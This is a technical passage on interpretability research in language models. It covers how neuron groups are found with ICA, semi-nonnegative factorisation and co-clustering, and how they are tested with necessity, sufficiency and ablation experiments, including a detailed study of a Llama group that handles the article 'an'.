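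They then masked all ten networks together, which removed less than 2% of the entries, and compared this with masking a random 15%.

| GPT-2 task | Normal | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

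The entries in these networks matter more than average entries. But a random sample is a weak comparison, because ICA picks entries that vary a lot. A better control would mask the same number of high-variance entries, chosen without ICA. If that did as much damage, the grouping would have added nothing.

The networks also seem to overlap considerably. The sizes of the ten networks for news topics add up to 366 entries, but in a later test on the same task, ten networks together contained only 86 different entries. If these are the same networks, each entry belongs to more than four of them on average.

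In Qwen and ChatGLM, masking ten networks had even larger effects. Qwen's accuracy on sentiment fell from 84.4% to zero. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right, and zero accuracy suggests that the model no longer gave a usable answer. In one example, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGLM to summarise a news article and masked one network at a time. Masking one network left it repeating "12,000,000", but masking the largest, with 4,016 entries, still left a readable summary. The networks that caused a collapse may support text generation in general rather than any particular skill. Switching off strongly varying outputs may also put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

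For the opposite test, Liu and colleagues kept only the entries in the networks and masked all others. Ten networks were usually far too few. With 128 networks, GPT-2 kept 830 entries, or 9% of the total, and classified news topics with 84.6% accuracy. ChatGLM needed 14,854 entries, or 13%, to reach 93.0% on sentiment, close to its normal 93.9%. The results for grammatical acceptability are less impressive, because a model that calls every sentence acceptable would score 69.13%, the same as Qwen scored both normally and with most entries masked.

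The preservation test always used the combined entries of many networks. It is good evidence that a small part of the MLP output is enough for these tasks, but it doesn't show that the division into networks is right, because any other division of the same entries would have given the same results.

### From Ecco to semi-nonnegative factorisation

Nonnegative matrix factorisation also describes a table as a sum of patterns. The patterns needn't be independent, but they can't contain negative numbers, so they never cancel each other out. Shafran and colleagues, whose method builds on this factorisation, cite 1999 work in which the restriction to nonnegative numbers led to patterns that corresponded to parts of objects.

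Ecco, an early open-source library for language models, includes this kind of factorisation. Alammar introduced it in *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, with interactive displays of how single neurons and groups of neurons respond to the tokens of a text. These displays help users explore a model, but users still have to test whether a group affects the output. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation also can't represent negative activations, which are common in gated MLPs.

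Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use a version that does allow them. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) approximates a table $A$ of hidden-neuron activations, with one column per token, by

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, which assigns a positive or negative weight to each neuron. $Y$ gives the strength of each feature at each token, and its entries can't be negative. The following example has three neurons, two features and three tokens. Only the first feature is present at token 1, only the second at token 2, and both at token 3.

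| Neuron | Weight in feature 1 | Weight in feature 2 | Activation at token 1 | Activation at token 2 | Activation at token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neuron B belongs to both features, but its activation at token 3 is zero because the two contributions cancel. A method that counts only active neurons would leave B out at that token, whereas factorisation can recover both features from A and C.

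Shafran and colleagues start from random values, then alternate between finding the best $Z$ for the current $Y$ and multiplying each entry of $Y$ by a nonnegative factor, which keeps it from becoming negative. After each round, they keep the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in each feature and set the rest to zero. Each feature is therefore a small group of neurons, about 143 of the 14,336 in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and $Y$ shows at which tokens the group was active.

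### Testing the features

For their main tests, Shafran and colleagues used only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts. They extracted between 100 and 400 features from each layer they studied and had GPT-4o-mini describe the tokens on which each feature was strongest. One feature in Llama was active on forms of the word "resonate", and another on words for implementing or establishing something. In new sentences, more than three quarters of the features matched text about the described concept better than unrelated text, which is similar to the result for published SAEs.

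They then used the features to steer the model, changing its activations to push its output towards a concept. They gave it the prompt "I think that" and added each feature at seven strengths, with either sign, generating eight continuations each time. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. Each feature's final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best strength and sign. For example, a concept rating of 0.3 and a fluency rating of 1.5 give a score of 0.5.

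SNMF features did better than SAE features in every layer tested of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on unrelated sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The scores were still low. On a scale that goes up to 2, the SNMF average in Llama was 0.10 in the first layer, rose to 0.45 in layer 23 and fell to 0.31 in the last layer. Smaller groups worked better than larger ones. When Shafran and colleagues kept 10% of the weights instead of 1%, the score in layer 23 fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

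Part of SNMF's advantage over SAEs may come from the data. SNMF's features came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts, while the published SAEs were trained on general text, and Shafran and colleagues picked the SAE features at random. They also trained SAEs on the same 200 sentences, but found training unstable with so little data. For later layers, they described every method's features partly by the tokens those features made more likely, which makes the steering test easier to pass for all methods.

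Shafran and colleagues' experiment on days of the week gives better evidence that the groups mean something. They found a feature for each day in GPT-2 models, and the seven features shared a core set of neurons. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying this core raised the logits of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying only the neurons unique to Thursday raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the others by between −1.7 and 0.6. Amplifying only the neurons unique to Tuesday raised "Tuesday" by just 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2, so these neurons worked mostly by suppression.

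A method that assigns each neuron to a single group couldn't represent this arrangement. The experiment also shows that neurons with the same general topic can have opposite effects on a particular word. Amplifying these neurons shows what they can do at higher activations, but not how much the model depends on them in ordinary text.

Shafran and colleagues looked for broader groups by factorising the features repeatedly, using fewer features each time. For example, features for Saturday and Sunday merged into one for the weekend. They tested such hierarchies in Llama by checking whether a broad feature promoted the same tokens as the narrower features it contained. The broad feature's 50 most promoted tokens included 46% of the tokens that the narrower features promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated features.

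### Extending factorisation across layers

Shafran and colleagues apply SNMF to each layer separately, so it finds groups within a layer but doesn't link, for example, a weekday feature in layer 5 to one in layer 10. The simplest extension would be to stack the layers into one table, with a row for every neuron in the model and a column for every token, but this would raise several problems.

SNMF minimises the squared error, so layers with large activations would dominate a joint factorisation. If activations in one layer were twice as large as in another, the same relative error would count four times as much. Rescaling the activations in each layer would help. The rule of keeping 1% of weights would also need to change, because 1% of the 430,080 neurons in 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,300, far too many for a narrow function. Keeping a smaller percentage across all layers could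 select neurons from only one layer, while keeping a fixed number per layer would force every group to include neurons from irrelevant layers.

Steering would also become harder to interpret. Within one layer, the output weights determine exactly what a feature adds to the residual stream. If a group contains neurons in layers 5 and 10, amplifying those in layer 5 may itself change those in layer 10. A researcher would then have to choose between adding the planned amount to the later neurons and setting them to a fixed value.

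Even a larger factorisation would group neurons by activation, which can be a poor guide to influence. One solution would be to factorise attribution scores instead. The lists that Shilov and colleagues collected would give a table with 1.5 billion scores and zeros everywhere else. None of the scores is negative, so ordinary nonnegative factorisation would be enough, and would let groups overlap.

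In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2026) apply a similar approach to a model's weights. For each example, they measure how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the weights. They then express these measurements as sums of nonnegative components, using a method they call *NPEFF*. The method can cover weights in several layers, but its components are patterns of weights rather than groups of neurons.

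### Choosing between the methods

| | Co-clustering with IterD | ICA | SNMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Hidden neurons | MLP output entries | Hidden neurons |
| Layers in one group | Several | Several | One |
| Inputs | Whole texts | Tokens | Tokens |
| Can groups overlap? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negative activations | Treated like positive ones | Kept | Kept |
| Groups in the main experiments | 5 to 20 | 10 to 512 | 100 to 400 |

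ICA and SNMF both keep negative activations but treat them differently. In ICA, the same network can be positive at one token and negative at another. Its overall sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both a signal and its column in $A$ leaves the table unchanged. In SNMF, a feature's strength can't be negative, so a pattern and its reverse need two features. This suits gated neurons, whose positive and negative activations often occur in different contexts. Yu and colleagues take absolute values, which removes the distinction between positive and negative activations.

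All three methods require the number of groups in advance, and none of the experiments used more than a few hundred, whereas Shilov and colleagues found thousands of small communities. A module of 35,000 neurons might correspond to programming in general, but not to something as specific as the choice between "a" and "an".

The methods need more memory and computation as the number of groups and the amount of data grow. Yu and colleagues' table for the 7B model has about 3.7 billion entries, which take up about 15 gigabytes at four bytes each, and IterD has to go through them repeatedly. ICA needs little computation for a short text, but it can't extract more components than the text has tokens. SNMF took about 3,300 rounds on average for a layer of Llama when it started from random values, and about 1,500 when it started from k-means. Each round is quick for 200 sentences and 100 features,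 but with 30 layers, ten million tokens and 5,000 features, it would take several million times as much computation unless the table were mostly zeros.

A graph of attribution scores is currently the more practical choice for finding small groups that extend across layers. SNMF is better for finding how neurons in one layer combine, particularly when related concepts share some of them. Co-clustering can give a rough map of which neurons respond to which kinds of text. ICA is harder to recommend, at least in the form Liu and colleagues used, because its networks hardly recurred in the largest model they tested.

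## Testing whether a group matters for the output

Graphs and factorisations produce candidate groups of neurons that score highly or are active on the same inputs. To find out whether a model depends on a group, researchers have to change the group's activations and compare the model's predictions before and after. Shilov and colleagues do this with three tests, which they call necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity.

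### The three tests

The procedure applies to one group and one prompt at a time:

1. Take a prompt that played no part in building the graph and has at least one of the group's neurons among its 150 highest-scoring neurons.
2. Run the model and record its next-token probabilities, $p$.
3. Choose a set $S$ of layers that contain neurons from the group $C$.
4. Run the model three more times, setting some MLP neurons in $S$ to zero at the last token. Remove only the group in one run, everything except the group in another, and everything including the group in the last.
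5. Measure the KL divergence between $p$ and the result of each run.

$$\text{Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p\,\|\,p^{-C_S}\right), \qquad \text{Suff} = D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p\,\|\,p^{C|S}\right), \qquad \text{LayerNec} = D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p\,\|\,p^{-S}\right).$$

Here $p^{-C_S}$ is the distribution without the group's neurons in $S$, $p^{C|S}$ is the distribution when only the group's neurons and the always-on neurons are kept in $S$, and $p^{-S}$ is the distribution when only the always-on neurons are kept there. A "sufficient" group is therefore one that suffices together with the always-on neurons. Attention, the layers outside $S$ and all earlier tokens run as usual, so the tests measure only what the MLP neurons in $S$ contribute at the last token.

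A group passes if necessity and layer necessity are both at least 0.7 and sufficiency is at most 0.2. When the model is practically certain of one token, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that token's new probability, so a divergence of 0.7 means the probability has fallen to about 0.50, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 0.82. When the model is less certain, the sufficiency limit allows noticeable changes. In the earlier "a cup of" example, a divergence of 0.18 would count as preserving the prediction, although "tea" had fallen level with "coffee".

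Sufficiency is weak evidence that a group matters unless layer necessity also holds. If the model makes the same prediction with all the neurons in $S$ removed, then an empty group passes the sufficiency test, and any small group from $S$ usually will too.

### Four invented groups

In the following examples, the model gives its predicted token a probability close to 1 before any intervention. The table shows that token's probability after each intervention, with the KL divergence in brackets.

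| Group | Group removed | Only the group kept | All removed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.08 (2.53) | All three |
| B | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.10 (2.30) | Sufficiency, layer necessity |
| C | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.10 (2.30) | Necessity, layer necessity |
| D | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.96 (0.04) | Sufficiency |

Group A accounts for most of what these layers contribute to the prediction. The result doesn't show that every neuron in the group is needed, or what the group computes.

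The network still makes the prediction if either group B or the other neurons in the same layers are removed, but not if both are. Anyone who removed only group B would wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with the prediction.

The model's prediction depends on Group C, but the group can't preserve that prediction without other neurons in these layers. The search may have found only some of the neurons that work together, or the computation may involve too many neurons to form a small group.

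Nothing follows about group D, because its layers hardly affect this prediction. It may still matter on other prompts.

A group can also pass necessity and sufficiency but fail layer necessity. This can happen when the group suppresses neurons in a later layer of $S$ that would disrupt the prediction if they became active. Removing only the group activates these neurons, but removing everything in $S$ removes them too, which leaves the prediction intact. The combined rule then rejects the group even though the model needs it.

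### How many predictions the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt "explained" if at least one group passes all three tests in the same set of layers. They tested the pooled groups from all six resolutions on the held-out prompts.

| Layers in which one group passes | Largest group allowed | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
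| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

"Explained" refers to what some layers contribute, not to the whole prediction. When a group passes in one layer, the other 31 MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B and all of its attention layers are still intact. Even when twelve MLP layers are explained, the other 20 and all the attention layers are not. For example, a group in the first seven layers detects the plural ending of a word such as "NGOs". Even if the group passes the tests, that doesn't explain how later layers use this information to choose "are".

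A group that passes in only one layer is not evidence of a cross-layer group. For example, the group that suppresses the word "fraction" consists of two neurons, both in layer 29. Such cases can't make up much of the total, because some group passes in at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts, which is more than four fifths of the prompts explained.

But passing in four layers doesn't show that all four matter. Suppose a group has one important neuron in layer 10 and three unimportant ones in layers 3, 6 and 20, and that the rest of those three layers hardly affects the prediction. Removing the group then does damage because of layer 10, and keeping only the group works for the same reason. The group passes in four layers although only one does any work. Single neurons can certainly matter a great deal. In a group of seven neurons over four layers that copies names from earlier in the text,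 removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. (All other neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, were already off.)

To rule this out, researchers could keep only the group's neurons from a single layer and remove everything else in $S$. If the whole group preserves the prediction but no single layer's neurons do, the group depends on several layers. The figures for four and twelve layers don't include this check, so they are best read as upper limits on how often a discovered group needs that many layers.

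### Many chances to pass

A group can pass in only some of its layers. Shilov and colleagues test every "subspan" of a group's ordered list of layers, which appears to mean every unbroken stretch of that list. A group in layers 2, 5, 8 and 12 has ten: four single layers, three pairs, two sets of three and the whole list. This is reasonable, since a group may matter in only some of its layers on a given prompt, but it also gives large groups many chances to pass. A group in 15 layers has 120 stretches. If each had a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, independently of the others, the group would pass on 11% of prompts. The real chances aren't independent, because the stretches overlap. But having many groups also makes lucky passes more likely, because a prompt counts as explained if any one of thousands of groups passes.

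The shuffled groups described earlier address much of this concern. They had the same chances to pass as the original groups but covered less than a third as many prompts, so repeated testing alone can't explain the result.

However, this comparison counted prompts with at least one explained layer. There is no figure for shuffled groups at four or twelve layers, which would be more relevant to cross-layer groups. Shuffled groups would probably do worse on those counts, since their neurons would have to replace the rest of several layers at once.

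A baseline for the whole collection also can't show which groups are real. That requires comparing the number of prompts on which each group passed with the number on which it was tested. Passing on 12 prompts is much stronger evidence that a group is real if it was tested on 20 prompts than if it was tested on 50,000.

The prompts are new, but the search still picks the layers that work for each prompt. A stricter test would fix the layers in advance, as Shilov and colleagues did for the group that handles "an". They used the same six layers for 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in that word.

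### Zero, average or another input's value

An ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, divides a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling replaces the deviation with one from a different input.

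None of these reliably removes a neuron's information and nothing else. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare them on a single scale. They use pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the statement in question, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, $m$ the midpoint between them, and $v$ the replacement value. The "dose" is then

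$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. For example, if a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, a dose of −1 changes its activation on the true statement from 3 to 1.

| Replacement | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
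| None | 3 | 1 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 2 | 0 |
| Value on the false statement | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Value on an unrelated text | 6 | 4 |

Zero ablation pushes this neuron's activation past its value for a false statement, so later layers may receive a stronger signal for "false" than any normal statement would produce. Resampling from an unrelated text instead strengthens the signal for "true". Mean ablation works better if the average activation is close to 2, but the average over a large collection of text could be far from that.

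Some of the damage from an ablation can come from the unusual state it creates, so the choice of replacement values matters. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several choices by replacing a random half of the values inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 49.7% with averages and 48.0% with zeros. With values recorded on random characters, random tokens or generated text, it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. The same half was replaced each time, so the extra damage came from the replacement values. Using values recorded on such text is a harsh form of resampling, and values from similar prompts would probably do less harm.

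Zero and mean ablation can give similar results when removing small sets of components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on maths word problems by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. But mean ablation doesn't always distinguish clearly between sets. In *Thinking Sparks!*, using it to remove either of two different sets of heads lowered a score from about 60 to about 50.

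The choice between zeros and averages probably matters more for testing sufficiency, where researchers replace nearly everything. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that eight components were enough for a model the size of GPT-2 small to make the same prediction, with every other MLP neuron and attention channel at that token set to zero. Across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Setting components to zero also removes these opposing contributions, so a small group may seem sufficient partly because few of them remain. Using averages would keep some of them.

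The group for "an" shows signs of such opposition. Removing its six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, but removing nearly all the neurons in the same six layers, including those six, gave only 3.15. The other neurons seem to push the prediction further from the original when the group is missing. Shilov and colleagues use only zero ablation, so their coverage might be lower if they replaced activations with averages instead. Repeating the sufficiency test with averages on a sample of prompts would test this.

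An unusual state can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often move a model's internal representations outside their normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use but that gives the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers usually can't tell these cases apart, because nobody knows the true mechanism in a real network. Unusual states can therefore make a group look necessary by doing damage unrelated to its function, or make it look sufficient by activating a different pathway to the same output.

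### When later layers compensate

A group can contribute a lot to a prediction and still fail the necessity test, because later layers make up for part of its loss. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors that adjacent layers write to the residual stream pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but those from layers further apart did not. This pattern between adjacent layers also appeared in four other model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi, and was strongest in the first two thirds of the network.

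They then changed how much of a layer's contribution reached the next layer. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer instead wrote partly in its direction, especially early in the network, which restored some of what was missing. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole layer's contribution creates an unusual state, and that this effect may have a different cause from the normal opposition between layers. They also didn't test small groups of neurons, so it isn't clear how much of a group's effect the next layer would restore.

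Ahmad and colleagues argue that this often happens without any backup switching on after the damage. Suppose neuron A adds 5 to a logit, and a later neuron B reads A's output and always subtracts 40% of it, so together they add 3. Ablating A removes its 5 but also B's −2, so the logit falls by only 3. B seems to have compensated because it no longer has any output from A to subtract from.

To test this idea, they asked four models, including Llama 3 8B, whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these "core" neurons gradually and measured how much later neurons and other weight-based directions supported the right verdict. If a backup switches on only after enough damage, its support should stay flat and then rise. If it opposes the core all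 along, its support should change in a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is negative if the later direction opposes the core. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 responded reliably to the core; 52 opposed it and 16 passed its signal on. In the median case, a line fitted at three doses predicted the response at two further doses to within 9% of the response's range. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B normally opposed the right verdict by 2.1 on the logit scale, but supported it by 3.9 once the core's signal was reversed strongly enough.

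Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task at one token position, and they chose directions linked to words about truth and falsity. The two extra doses fell between the three used to fit the lines, so another smooth curve might fit as well. But Patrawala and colleagues also found a nearly linear response, and the opposition was already present in undamaged runs. Both results suggest that much of what looks like repair happens because this normal opposition stops.

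In the example, ablation correctly measures A's total effect as 3 but underestimates A's direct effect of 5. A low necessity score can therefore mean that a group has little effect, that other neurons have the same effect, or that later neurons usually cancel part of the group's effect. Removing the group together with neurons suspected of compensating can help separate these explanations. Compensation can also make a group look more sufficient than it is, because layers outside $S$ may restore some of what the removed neurons contributed.

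### Controls to look for

A divergence or a drop in accuracy is hard to judge without a comparison. Readers should look for the following controls:

- Random groups of the same size, from the same layers, whose neurons score highly equally often. Almost any selected group will beat neurons picked blindly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build a control into their definition of necessity. They take the accuracy after removing a random set of the same size and type, subtract the accuracy after removing the selected set, and divide by normal accuracy. If accuracy is normally 90%, falls to 80% with a random set removed and to 35% with the selected set removed, necessity is 0.5.

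- Held-out prompts, for choosing layers and thresholds as well as for finding the group. Shilov and colleagues' groups covered 10.21% of the prompts used to build the graph and 10.28% of new ones, so they weren't just fitted to particular prompts. But both sets came from the same sources, and prompts from a different source would be a harder test.

- Unrelated tasks. A group that damages every task may support text generation in general. Li and Subramani removed sets of important neurons for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on it by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did, depending on the attribution method. For sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. Their sets of neurons were far larger than the groups that Shilov and colleagues allow, so small groups need their own test.

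- A second replacement value. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zeros and averages, which makes it less likely that their results came from one kind of unusual state.

- Evidence that the sufficiency test can tell good groups from bad ones, and enough prompts to see the difference. Oskin checks that predictions survive more often as the number of kept components grows. On 28 predictions, components found by tracing dependencies backwards preserved the answer in 54% of cases, compared with 32% for an equally large set of the strongest direct contributors. On 150 predictions, the order reversed, with 60% for the traced components and 65% for the direct contributors.

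## Matching a group to a linguistic rule

Passing the causal tests shows that a group affects some of a model's predictions, but not what those predictions have in common. To describe a group, researchers collect the prompts on which it passes and compare the model's predictions with and without it. A full description covers the trigger (the kind of prompt on which the group matters) and the effect (how the group changes the prediction). Researchers can then test each part on new prompts.

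Shilov and colleagues examined in detail the group in Llama-3.1-8B that handles the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the group, its top prediction is "crucial", at 33%, which fits the meaning but not the article. This suggests that the group makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an".

### Precision and recall

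Precision is the share of prompts that fit a group's description, among those on which the group passes. Recall is the share of prompts on which the group passes, among those that fit the description. A group that mattered only for the phrase "for an hour" would have perfect precision but very low recall for the description "prompts ending in 'an'".

The full "an" group passed on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in the token "an", which was always the article and never part of a longer word.

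Those prompts can't show recall, because the group had already passed on all of them. Shilov and colleagues therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", whether or not the group passed on them. They tested six of the group's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Four always-on neurons in those layers stayed active throughout.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top word's probability |
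|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove the six and all others except the always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Before any intervention, the top word had an average probability of 0.57. Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers were therefore enough to preserve most predictions fairly well.

Judging by the medians, removing the six neurons seriously damaged the prediction on more than half of the prompts, and keeping them preserved it on more than half. The medians don't give recall as a percentage, because a prompt can pass one test and fail another. On a small share of prompts, removing the neurons changed almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues give the example "to give you an", which is usually followed by "example". The phrase probably determines the next word by itself, so the group matters mainly when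 the article has to rule out words that would otherwise fit.

These results give more evidence about what activates the group than about what the group does. KL divergence and the change in the top word's probability measure how much a prediction changes, but not whether it shifts away from words that start with a vowel sound. A more direct test would add up the probabilities of all words that can follow "an", before and after the ablation. It should count "hour" but not "university", because the rule depends on a word's first sound, not its first letter.

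A description that gives only the trigger, or only the word involved, can also make different functions look the same. *we found an neuron in gpt 2*, an online post, describes a neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large that helps the model predict "an". In a text about picking fruit, the model predicts "an" after a mention of an apple tree and "a" after a mention of a lemon tree. Copying this neuron's activation from the apple text into the lemon text restored 50% of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Both this neuron and the Llama group could be labelled "handles 'an'", but the neuron promotes the article and the group promotes the word after it.

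### Why removing six neurons can do more damage

Removing just the six neurons gave a larger median divergence than removing nearly everything in their layers, including the six. Shilov and colleagues call the two effects comparable and don't explain the difference.

The other neurons in these layers may raise the logits of words that fit the sentence but not the article. Suppose "essential" and "crucial" are the only candidates, and the rest of the network gives "crucial" a logit 1 higher than "essential". Suppose also that the group adds 5 to the logit of "essential", and the other neurons in the group's layers add 2 to the logit of "crucial".

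| Neurons kept in these layers | Lead of "essential" in logits | Probability of "essential" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| All except the group | −3 | 0.05 | 2.33 |
| None | −1 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Only the group | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The other neurons make the model only slightly less confident while the group is in place. If the group is removed, nothing outweighs them, and the prediction is worse than if the other neurons were removed too.

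This kind of opposition does occur in other tasks. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models choose the right number of closing parentheses in code. They found many attention heads and MLP neurons that each promoted closing tokens, often wrong ones along with the right one. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head favoured the right token almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. In GPT-2 Large, copying all of layer 31 from the apple text restored 49% of the difference between "an" and "a", slightly less than copying the one neuron.

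Zero ablation could also be responsible, because it puts the network in an unusual state. For example, setting the layer-2 neuron to zero may cause neurons in later layers to write something misleading. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "spoofing" and distinguishes it from losing the information the removed component carried. Consistent with this, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required larger circuits to maintain good performance. Removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers would also remove many of the neurons that write something misleading.

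Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing the six neurons while holding the others in those layers at their original activations. If the damage stayed the same, that would mean the other neurons normally oppose the prediction, and if it shrank, that would mean they were reacting to the removal.

The difference may also be less important than it looks from the medians, because the average change in the top word's probability was similar, at 0.42 and 0.38. KL divergence is very sensitive to how close to zero a likely word's probability falls. A word whose probability drops from 0.75 to 0.01 contributes 3.2 to the divergence, while one that drops to 0.001 contributes 5.0, even though the model has practically stopped predicting the word in both cases.

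### Testing every combination

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues sampled 100 prompts on which the neurons passed the tests. They switched off all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing the six. The table shows some of the results.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
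| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron prevents most of the damage on its own, and adding the layer-5 neuron makes the result almost as good as with all six. Removing just one of these two neurons from the full group raises the divergence by at most about 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.59. The effect of removing several neurons therefore can't be calculated by adding up the effects of removing each one.

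Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. The results are also evidence against a strict chain, in which each neuron needs the output of the one before it. In such a chain, removing any neuron would break the chain, and the layer-14 neuron could do little without the other five.

The test shows redundancy only when nearly everything else in the six layers is off. In the intact model, other neurons may promote different words, so losing one or two of the six could matter more. The test also used 100 prompts on which the six neurons had already passed, so the group may be less robust on other "an" prompts.

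### A necessary group without a necessary member

Suppose a prediction holds as long as at least two of six neurons remain. Removing any one neuron then has no effect, but removing all six destroys the prediction, so the group is necessary even though no single neuron is. The "an" group behaves roughly like this, because some pairs preserve the prediction well while single neurons don't.

Philosophers call a related problem overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that would each have been enough alone. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research tends to miss such causes because it usually tests whether an effect disappears when one cause is removed.

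A necessary group may also include neurons that don't contribute. They may be in the group only because they tend to score highly on the same prompts as the other members. Testing every combination of neurons can reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra neuron, from 64 for six neurons to about 4.3 billion for 32. Larger groups would need a sample of combinations.

The group that copies names from earlier in the text has seven neurons in four layers between 23 and 27, and one of the neurons is critical. In one prompt, a passage about malware disguised as Delta.exe ends with "should check the", and the model predicts "Delta" with a probability of nearly 100%. Without the group, it predicts "location" with a probability of 85%.

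In the same kind of test as for "an", removing one of this group's neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. For an almost certain prediction, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that its probability fell to less than 0.1%. The neuron might produce most of the group's effect itself, or the other six might depend on its output. Keeping only this neuron and measuring how well it preserves predictions would help to distinguish these possibilities. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the group may work with induction heads, which are attention heads that copy continuations from earlier in the text, but they haven't tested this.

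### Four more groups

The following groups show why a single example is rarely enough to settle a description.

| Suggested function | Neurons | Layers | End of prompt | With the group | Without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9, from 0 to 29 | five envelopes so that there | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Detect plural -s | 9 | 7, from 0 to 6 | Finally, some NGOs | are (13%) | leaders (53%) |
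| Promote "each other" | 6 | 5, from 12 to 29 | come together to help | each (81%) | their (67%) |
| Close parentheses | 32 | 8, from 0 to 8 | class Solution(object | ): (96%) | : (92%) |

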